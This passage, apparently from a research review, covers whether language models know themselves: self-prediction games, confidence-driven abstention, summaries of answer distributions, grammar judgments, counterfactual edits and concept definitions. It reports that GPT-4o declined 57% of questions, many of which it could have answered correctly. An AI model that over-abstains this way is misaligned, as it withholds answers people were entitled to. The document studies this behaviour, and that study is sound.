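The second game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the first test and a message that its earlier answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. Without seeing that earlier answer, it has to give a different one. Ackerman compares this to retaking a test after you have forgotten your answers, when you can still work out what you probably put and avoid it.

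Answers sometimes change for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes a share $c_0$ of its answers after the neutral message and $c_1$ after being told it was wrong, its score is

$$\frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored well below that.

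A model could also raise its score without predicting anything, by guessing at random or by choosing an option it considers implausible, so Ackerman checked for both. The models with raised scores did better than chance on the questions they had originally got wrong, which random guessing would not achieve. Most models also favoured their original second choice, which a model choosing implausible options would not do. The last check was whether the model's probabilities had become more spread out, which might mean it was just adding noise. Of the twelve models with token probabilities, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

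Models that were good at one skill were not always good at the other. OpenAI's models did best at avoiding their earlier answers but were poor at handing questions over. Grok 3 sometimes passed on a question and volunteered what it would have answered, and on short factual questions this often matched its original answer. On those same questions, it failed to avoid its original answers in the Second Chance Game. A model may be able to predict its answer but not use the prediction when the task calls for it.

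The models changed answers they had been unsure of more often than answers they had been sure of. If they were predicting their earlier answers, they should have found the sure ones easiest to avoid, since those are the most predictable. Ackerman takes this as a sign that models predict themselves differently from people. A model may also keep an answer it is sure of because it treats the message that the answer was wrong as false. The game would then count a justified refusal to change as a failure of self-prediction.

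### Confidence and willingness to answer

Instead of giving the model a teammate, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let it decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 four-option questions twice, adding a fifth option to abstain the second time. They used a separate set of questions to calibrate its token probabilities from the first round. The resulting confidence predicted which questions it would later decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

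The model declined 57% of the questions, but this raised its accuracy only from 64% on the full set to 69% on the questions it still answered. If its answers to those questions stayed the same, it had originally answered about 340 of the 566 declined questions correctly. The instructions encouraged this caution by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option and adding that it was better to be safe than sorry.

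Abstention rates under these instructions ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models analysed. The researchers excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. They also told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Its choices reflected its confidence, but also a strong tendency to abstain.

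Wang, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they put a price on mistakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), they told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points and abstaining scored zero. A model with confidence $c$ can expect $c - \lambda(1-c)$ points from answering, so it should answer only when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

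The threshold is 50% when the penalty for a mistake is one point, 91% when it is ten points and 99% when it is a hundred. The models barely changed their behaviour as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 Nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, yet when the penalty was ten points or more, its choices followed the rule only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference to any of them.

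Wang and colleagues then applied the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. All ten models scored better, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had ignored useful information in their stated confidence. But at these high penalties all ten still averaged below zero, the score for never answering. Much of the gain therefore came from answering less. The stated confidence was still too high to rely on when deciding whether to answer.

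These results conflict with the idea that a single level of confidence drives both what a model says and what it does. Kumaran tested this relationship by having models answer a question and state their confidence, without telling them that a further decision would follow. In a separate step, the model saw its answer and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each signal, one for how well it predicted whether the answer was correct and one for how well it predicted whether the model kept or withdrew the answer.

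Kumaran tested four models without step-by-step reasoning on two question sets each. Confidence stated in words such as "almost certain" predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median gap was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the model's decision but barely predicted correctness. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

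However, the agreement between statement and decision may not come from privileged access. The model reads and judges its own answer in both steps, so it could report high confidence in an answer and decide to keep it merely because the answer sounds plausible. Another model reading the same answer might predict the decision equally well, and the comparison of AUROCs can't rule that out.

### Can a model describe the range of its answers?

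A model's single choice between answering and abstaining reveals very little about its uncertainty. Asking the same question repeatedly reveals more, because it produces a range of answers to compare with the model's own description of them. If a model names Barton as Australia's first prime minister in most replies and Deakin in the others, an accurate self-report would include both names and indicate that Barton is more likely. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can give such a report.

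Their score is based on filling in a blank. They collect 50 answers from the model, then take another answer and blank out one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." A second model, the judge, predicts the missing word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. In the researchers' illustration, the judge gives Barton 78% and Deakin 18% after reading the answers, and 70% and 28% after reading the summary. Turning one prediction into the other requires moving about a tenth of the probability.

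In symbols, with $q$ for the question, $s$ for the summary, $a_1, \ldots, a_{50}$ for the answers, $b_i$ for the missing word and $b_{-i}$ for the rest of the sentence, the score is

$$\text{SelfReflect} = \mathbb{E}\Big[W_1\big(p(b_i \mid q, s, b_{-i}),\; p(b_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{50}, b_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The average runs over many blanked-out words, answers and questions, and lower is better. The score ranked the better summary higher in 93% of pairs where the worse one was accurate but left something out. It also agreed with people's preferences almost as well as people agreed with one another.

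The researchers tested 20 models on factual questions. As a baseline, they scored each model's ordinary single answer as if it were a summary. They then asked the model to summarise all the possible answers, with or without written reasoning first. Finally, they showed the model a batch of its own answers and asked it to summarise them. The table gives scores for five of the models, multiplied by 1,000.

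| Model | Single answer | Asked for a summary | Reasoning, then summary | Shown 20 of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for a summary never scored more than two points above the single answer, and often scored lower. Four models trained to reason at length did no better. Showing a model its own answers helped nearly every time, but this isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the model was summarising text in front of it. People given the same kind of text did about as well.

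To see what was going wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues looked at the summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning. The summaries offered several possibilities 85% of the time when the model's repeated answers differed, and 67% of the time when they all agreed. So what the summaries said was only weakly related to whether the model's answers varied.

The instructions may explain part of this, because a model asked to list every possible answer will tend to list several, even if it would only ever give one. Gemma 3 27B's repeated answers all agreed on 71% of questions, and for those questions the single answer is already the best possible summary. The test therefore penalises a model for following the prompt as well as for misdescribing itself. The extra possibilities can also help the user. Qwen's summaries included the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 71% for its single answers.

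Written reasoning may help more when a model only has to report its confidence in one answer. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it stated its confidence straight after answering. Forcing it to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more informative. They suggest that the reasoning lets the model explore different answers, much as repeated sampling does. A model might therefore be able to say how sure it is of one answer without being able to describe all the other answers it could have given.

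### Judgments about grammar

Repeated sampling estimates how likely a model is to produce a piece of text, but with an open model, researchers can read that probability directly. Linguists have long studied grammar by asking people whether a sentence sounds right, on the assumption that the answers reveal the rules people use when they speak. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used models' probabilities to test whether the same assumption holds for them.

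They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". For each pair, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the network assigns to the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. They swapped the order of the sentences in the either-or questions so that any bias toward the first option would cancel out.

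All 21 models did better than chance on both measures, and most did well, so they could generally understand the questions. But their judgments predicted their own probabilities poorly. On the 294 pairs where the models didn't nearly all agree, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25.

A weak correlation could still reflect some privileged access, so Song and colleagues compared each model's judgments with the probabilities of every other model. Some of these models were nearly identical, trained in the same way from different random starting values. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its judgments should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The judgments matched similar models' probabilities better than dissimilar models', but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. A second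 experiment, in which models chose the better of two words to continue a text, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words that have no correct continuation.

Comparing a model with its twin guards against mistaking general knowledge for self-knowledge, which accuracy benchmarks can't do. But it also makes privileged access hard to detect, because twins assign such similar probabilities that a model reading its own would predict its twin's nearly as well. An advantage would be easier to detect in the comparison with less similar models, but none appeared there either. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently.

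These judgments also may not be self-reports at all. The question "Is the following sentence acceptable in English?" is about English, so a model could answer it from descriptions of grammar in its training data, without using the probabilities it writes with. The answer would then be true of English but describe the model poorly. It would mislead linguists who use such questions to find out what a model has learned, but it would not be a false statement by the model about itself.

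## Experiments that ask what change would flip a decision

Researchers can ask a model, "What would have had to be different for you to decide the other way?" This question is clearly about the model, whereas a question about grammar may not be. They call the answer a counterfactual explanation, and they can test it by making the change and asking the model to decide again in a fresh context.

It is harder to tell whether a smaller change would have been enough. A paragraph can be edited in endless ways, so nobody can find the smallest edit that works. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models tasks small enough for the researchers to try every possible case.

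### Mapping the whole boundary

In their income task, a model read a person's age and education and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The task had 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 combinations. A house-price task had 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and a heart-disease task had 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each model classified every combination, so the researchers knew exactly where its boundary lay.

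They then asked the model to revise each case so that its answer would have been the opposite. The model had already classified the revised case in a fresh context, so they only had to look up that answer.

They made this request in two ways. The open request simply asked for a revision. The smallest-edit request asked for one that fell "just the other side of your internal decision boundary" and explained how to measure the size of an edit. The measure was Gower's distance, which expresses each feature's change as a share of that feature's range and averages the shares over all $p$ features:

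$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}.$$

Identical cases have a distance of 0, and opposite corners of the table have a distance of 1. In the income task, ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and education has 23 steps. One extra year of age moves a person by $(1/79)/2 = 0.006$, and one extra level of education by $(1/23)/2 = 0.022$.

In an invented example, a model classifies a 30-year-old with an associate's degree as earning below $50,000. Its other classifications show that it would have chosen "above" if the person had a bachelor's degree, the next level up, or had the same degree but was at least 40. The bachelor's degree is the smaller change, measured at 0.022 compared with 0.063 for the ten extra years. The table shows how three possible replies would score.

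| Proposed revision | Model's answer in a fresh context | Distance | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 45, master's degree | Above | 0.138 | 0.117 |
| Age 33, associate's degree | Below | 0.019 | None, because the edit failed |
| Age 30, bachelor's degree | Above | 0.022 | 0 |

An edit is valid if it flips the answer, and a model's validity is the share of its edits that do. Minimality is how close a valid edit comes to the smallest one that would have worked. It is measured by excess distance, which is the distance of the edit minus the distance of the nearest case that would have flipped the answer. An exact match, like the bachelor's degree here, has an excess distance of zero. The average excess distance includes only valid edits.

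### Too far or not far enough

The seven models included Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. These are the averages over all seven.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, open request | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Validity, smallest-edit request | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Excess distance, open request | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance, smallest-edit request | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

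After the open request, the models' edits nearly always flipped the answer but went much further than needed. o3's edits worked every time, but overshot by 16% of the data's span on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time. Only 2.9% of edits across the models and tasks were exact matches.

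When asked for the smallest edit that would flip the decision, the models made tiny edits, most of which failed to flip it. Exact matches rose to 14.9%, with no model above 32% on any task. More capable models were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income (67%), o3 on house prices (40%) and a small DeepSeek model on heart disease (34%).

Overshooting is a less serious fault than suggesting an edit too small to change the decision. The model would have put the enormous house above $1.5 million, and the open request hadn't asked for a small change, so the answer was true but told the user almost nothing. When a small edit fails, the model's claim about its own decision is false. A clinician who believed such a claim would think a patient was much closer to a different classification than he was.

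A model could produce both patterns without having any information about its boundary. If it always proposed the biggest or smallest house, nearly every edit would work. If it always changed a case slightly in the obvious direction, its edits would work only when the case was already next to the boundary, and those edits would be close to the smallest possible. The results of the smallest-edit request resemble those of this second strategy. Averaged over all models and tasks, 28% of the edits were valid and 15% were exact matches, so more than half of the valid edits were the smallest possible. The low excess distance may therefore reflect which cases were easy rather than how precisely the models located their boundaries.

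The failures also seem to involve more than imprecision. If a model's estimates of its boundary were imprecise but unbiased, its edits should overshoot about as often as they undershoot, giving a validity of around 50%. On house prices, 80% of the small edits failed.

Even a valid edit can mislead a reader who generalises from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank's classifier. Raising an applicant's working hours flips the decision, but raising them further flips it back. Similarly, someone told that a blood pressure of 110 would have meant low risk will probably assume that 105 would too, but a validity test checks only the prediction at 110.

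### Why the small edits fail

Mayne and colleagues first checked that their results didn't depend on details of the method. The pattern held at a higher temperature, and it held for Llama 3.3 70B under 20 rewordings of each request. It also held for Llama under three other measures of distance, with the validity of small edits staying between 12% and 15%. (The paper says that this last test used house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance match the ones it gives elsewhere for income.)

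They then looked for causes of the failed edits. Llama's boundary was stable under 50 rewordings of the income prompt, and 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under all 50, so most of those edits were not borderline cases. If the boundary had moved with every rewording, even a model with perfect self-knowledge would have struggled to cross it by a small margin.

The models might also have been bad at measuring distance. The researchers tested each model 1,000 times by giving it a house and asking which of four others was closest. Guessing would score 25%. The four models without step-by-step reasoning scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may explain some of their failures. The three reasoning models scored 99% or 100%. Although o3 made no mistakes on this test, about 60% of its small edits to houses failed.

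The remaining possible explanation is poor self-prediction. To find the smallest edit that would change its decision, a model has to predict how it would classify the edited case. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found no explicit attempt to do this. The model discussed what makes houses expensive and often wrote as if the decision boundary belonged to another system.

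With the new prompt, the model had to propose a revision, predict its own answer, and then move closer to the original if the answer would flip or further away if it wouldn't. It had to try at least five revisions and keep the smallest one it expected to flip the answer. The model followed the plan, but validity only rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, it considered cutting a 10,000-square-foot house by 500 square feet. It decided this might be enough because floor area is a significant factor. That is a reason to expect some effect on the price, but not to expect the answer to flip.

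This explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on ruling out other explanations. The researchers also tested the boundary's stability only on Llama and read reasoning traces only from DeepSeek, and a trace may leave out much of what the network computes. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation. Other researchers have since trained models to predict the effects of edits.

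### Edits to ordinary text

People rarely describe a case to a chatbot as two to four numbers. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran a similar test on written text in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, using seven open models and six datasets. Each model answered a question, tried to rewrite the text so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the rewritten version in a fresh context.

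Validity depended heavily on the task. For the sentiment of film reviews, it was between 84% and 99% for six of the seven models. For school maths problems, it was between 0% and 13%. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated the final weight as 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is $2 \times (3 \times 3 + 2) = 22$, and the model itself answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

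The validity figures for maths are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they appear. The models had to reach a particular number, not just change their answer, and the researchers asked them to answer without showing any working. A model could fail because it can't design a problem with a given solution, or because it gets its own problem wrong.

The results changed greatly when the model could still see the earlier conversation. On maths, the validity of Mistral Small's edits rose from 0% in a fresh context to 86% when the request was still visible. The request included the target number, so the model could repeat it without solving the problem. Validity sometimes fell instead, as it did for a DeepSeek reasoning model on film reviews, from 92% to 54%. An edit that seems to work when a user tests it in the same chat may therefore not work in a new one.

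In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the answer. On reviews, that share was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. The larger Llama model also beat the smaller one on all six datasets in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, although they wrote that smaller models tended to do better.

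Kalyvas and colleagues did ask for minimal edits, yet their larger models succeeded where Mayne and colleagues' models failed. One reason is that an edit can change few words and still go far past the boundary. In the example in Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit keeps the sentence structure but turns a bad review into a glowing one. A lukewarm review would have been a much better test of where the model's boundary lies. Nobody knows what the smallest successful edit would have been, so high validity on text is compatible with the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found.

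These edits may not require a model to think about itself. The standard prompt gave the label that "the classifier" had assigned to the text and asked for a version that the classifier would label differently, without mentioning that the classifier was the same model. Anyone who can write a positive film review could do this well. Keeping the original prediction in the conversation made it clearer whose prediction the edit was meant to change, and gave the best results in 12 of 20 comparisons. Asking the model to name the decisive words first made the edits smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important. It didn't consistently flip more answers, so explanations can look more convincing without describing the model any better.

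### Newer models

All the models in Mayne and colleagues' study date from early 2025 or before. The closest thing to a replication on later models is the benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which covers 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. For some questions, a model must write an edit that would flip its answer. For others, it is shown an edit and must say whether its answer would change, the kind of judgement the six-step plan required.

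Some models change their answers more often than others, so raw accuracy at predicting those changes can mislead. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor that uses only how often the model's answer changes. A skill of zero means the model does no better than the dummy predictor.

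The models generally showed some skill at predicting when their answers would flip, but they made simple mistakes. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to one maths problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from the correct 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Several of the strongest models also predicted flips less well than smaller ones, which fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's general ability doesn't guarantee knowledge of its own decision boundary.

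Some of the apparent mistakes may be noise. In a programming task, Opus 4.7 used an explicit loop in two of five solutions. After an instruction to create variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, it used a loop in all five. The benchmark compares the majority answer before and after, so it counted this as a flip that Opus had failed to predict. But if Opus normally uses a loop 40% of the time, most solutions in another set of five would have used one about 32% of the time, and the benchmark would then have recorded no flip.

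The benchmark also doesn't map a complete boundary, so it can't show whether newer models still overshoot or undershoot. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did better, which gives some reason to expect more edits to be valid, but not more to be minimal.

### Explanations that help others predict the model

Some of the same researchers later made a more favourable case for self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model, the predictor, to guess the first model's answers to similar questions. The first model is not asked to find its own boundary. It might, for instance, predict that an employee will leave and explain that she has a low salary and has only just joined. The predictor then has to guess what the first model will say about an employee who has been there longer.

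The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, and the two cases in these pairs differed in at most two features. Five predictors made each guess twice, with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

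$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of $9.55/27.5$, which means they removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. Every model's explanations helped overall, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Models' own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, which is evidence of privileged access, but the advantage was small. It added between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points to the gain, and the other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit. The largest advantage, in the GPT-5 family, was roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred. Any capable model explaining the same answer would give a reader most of the same information.

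Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after about 5% to 15% of the explanations. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. On moral dilemmas like this one, the average gain from explanations was only 6%. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, meaning the explanations made predictions much worse.

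The models also stated high, medium or low confidence in their answers. Explanations raised accuracy by 12 points when confidence was high and by 5 points when it was low. Yet high-confidence answers were right only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for low-confidence answers. Low confidence was rare, and the pattern was less consistent in small models, but it suggests that stated confidence can indicate how well a model's explanation fits its behaviour even when it doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

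### Right on average, wrong at the boundary

These results are compatible with the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. Suppose a model classes patients as high risk from the age of 55, but its explanation gives the threshold as 45. Someone who uses the explanation to predict the model's answers for every fifth age from 30 to 80 will be wrong only at 45 and 50, and right for the other nine ages (82%). But if the model uses the stated threshold to find the smallest edit that would make a 40-year-old high risk, it will propose 45, and the edit will fail. A rough description of the boundary is good enough for most cases because they are some distance from it, but the smallest edit always lands right next to it.

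The favourable study also required less precision from explanations, because it sorted ages and other numbers into broad bands, such as 40 to 50, so an explanation could help without giving an exact threshold. Much of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation, and between 12% and 20% of the time with it. An explanation can prevent that mistake just by showing which features matter little, even if it is wrong about how much the important ones would have to change.

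Human readers may benefit less from explanations than model predictors do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared two model judges with 28 people on yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. But the judges could apparently decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of the gain may therefore come from judges guessing more often rather than guessing better.

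People's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This may partly come from seeing the questions a second time, but an explanation that raises confidence more than accuracy can leave readers worse off. The model judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so results from model predictors may not carry over to human readers.

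The participants' comments show where explanations fell short. GPT-4's response was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed one of the conditions, and a participant couldn't tell whether the model's answer would still be yes.

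## Experiments that compare definitions and predicted refusals with behaviour

A person can ask a model for the rule behind its decisions, which may be a definition ("a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables") or a policy ("I refuse requests for weapons instructions"). A model can often get a definition right by repeating textbooks, so a correct definition doesn't show how the model will sort actual cases. Researchers test this by giving it cases to sort.

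### Correct definitions, wrong classifications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, write a new example under extra constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting.

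In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote a verse that paired "out" with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Their formal definition starts from the idea that a few well-chosen questions are enough to test a person. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone counts the example $x$ as valid and 0 if not, and let $f^*$ be the correct version. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions that no person gets entirely right without understanding the whole concept. A model has potemkin understanding if

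$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*.$$

In the experiment, the keystone set is just the definition. After a correct definition, the reported failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing examples and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled only the classification figure, so that random guessing would score 1. The models got about 27% of classifications wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rightly objects to the doubling but halves all three figures, which makes the writing and editing failures look half as common as they were.

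The failures also differed by subject. These are averages over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| | Wrong classifications | Failed new examples | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of the game theory tasks required solving a puzzle as well as understanding a concept. One was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number was different and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, but a model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to build such a table.

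Some of the models' errors in the psychology classifications may be reasonable disagreements about borderline cases. Three hired experts voted on whether each of 40 posts showed a given bias, such as catastrophizing. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The game theory classifications are less ambiguous, because economics PhD students wrote examples that clearly did or didn't fit. The models still got 21% of those wrong, although DeepSeek-R1 missed only 9%.

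Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give the combination of answers that GPT-4o gave about rhyme. They didn't test any humans, and the LessWrong critique points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Eshuijs et al. (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer another reading, in which the model has separate abilities to explain, write and check rhymes but coordinates them poorly. They note that behaviour alone can't show whether the relevant circuitry is missing, unused, misapplied or overridden. On either reading, a correct definition is a poor guide to how the model will handle a particular case. When a model had also classified some cases correctly, its later classifications were only modestly more reliable.

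### Models that disagree with their own examples

A model could have an unusual concept of a sonnet and apply it consistently. To check for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own items and asked whether each was an example of the concept. This test needs no answer key because it compares a model's judgments only with what that model wrote earlier.

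The paper reports incoherence scores from 0.02 to 0.64, though the lowest overall score in its table is 0.03. These scores are also doubled, so the models' answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers on game theory conflicted 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

A model can have a low score and still apply a concept badly. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with only 2% of its own examples but misclassified about 24% of examples written by people. A model asked for an example will probably write an obvious one, so this test may be a poor measure of how it handles cases near the category boundary.

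The researchers then tried to measure inconsistency in a way that could apply to any subject. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had the model write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers in a separate query. Because a lenient grader could pass everything, the model also had to add a subtle error to each answer and grade that version. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones, a rate the paper doubles to 0.62.

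Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is a lower bound on misunderstanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. In their example, a model says that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. That is correct, but the model rejected it when grading. When a model wrongly accepts a bad answer, the test doesn't count the mistake, so the true number of mistakes should be higher.

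The argument is reasonable for the original answers, if every slip counts as a misunderstanding, but not for the rewritten ones. If the model tries to add an error but leaves the answer correct, "correct" is the right grade, yet the test counts it as a failure. Suppose a model answers and grades everything perfectly, but a third of its rewritten answers are still correct. If half of the graded answers are rewritten, a sixth of all grades will count as failures, and the doubled rate will be 0.33. The model would be bad at making deliberate mistakes, which is a much narrower fault than misunderstanding the subject.

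This could help explain why o3-mini hardly ever disagreed with its own examples even though 33% of its grades differed from the expected ones. The published rates combine original and rewritten answers, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

### Rules written as programs

People can disagree about what a definition in words implies for a particular case, but a program leaves less room for argument because anyone can run it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) used programs for this reason in *PotARCin*, a follow-up based on ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

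Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the rule for each puzzle as a Python program. In new contexts, they saw the same puzzle and had to judge whether five more pairs of grids followed the rule, create a pair, repair a faulty one, and produce a possible first grid when given the second.

The researchers report that models often contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. A correct program agreed with the model's answer on another task 99.1% of the time when that answer was correct, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong.

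The second figure is almost guaranteed for yes-or-no judgements. A correct program gives the right verdict, so a wrong verdict from the model must contradict it, unless the program has a fault that the checks missed. A more useful figure is how often models with a correct program judged wrongly. By the researchers' published counts, this was about 7% of judgements on the 400 public puzzles, ranging from 3% for GPT-5.4 to 17% for MiniMax M2.5. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, it was about 19%.

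Agreement is more informative when a model has to produce a grid. When GPT-5.4 worked backwards on the public puzzles, 65% of its wrong answers still agreed with its program. In those cases the model followed its stated rule, but the rule was slightly wrong.

The models had the most trouble with near misses. On the new puzzles, they wrongly accepted 47% to 71% of the pairs that contained a person's mistake, but at most 23% of the pairs produced by a damaged version of the correct program. The human mistakes often came from applying a similar but incorrect rule, so a model has to understand the rule precisely to reject them.

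Some of the inconsistency has a cause other than a gap between stating a rule and using it. Each task began in a fresh context, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have reached a different one. Beger and colleagues retested 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed on all five tasks. Running each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while running a single task five times exposed one in 20.2%. Most of these failures would therefore have appeared if the model had repeated one task.

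### Stated refusal policies

A model's statement about which requests it refuses is clearly a self-report, because the model's own behaviour creates that category. Nobody can say which requests belong in it without looking at what the model does. The rules of a haiku, by contrast, exist whether or not a model follows them.

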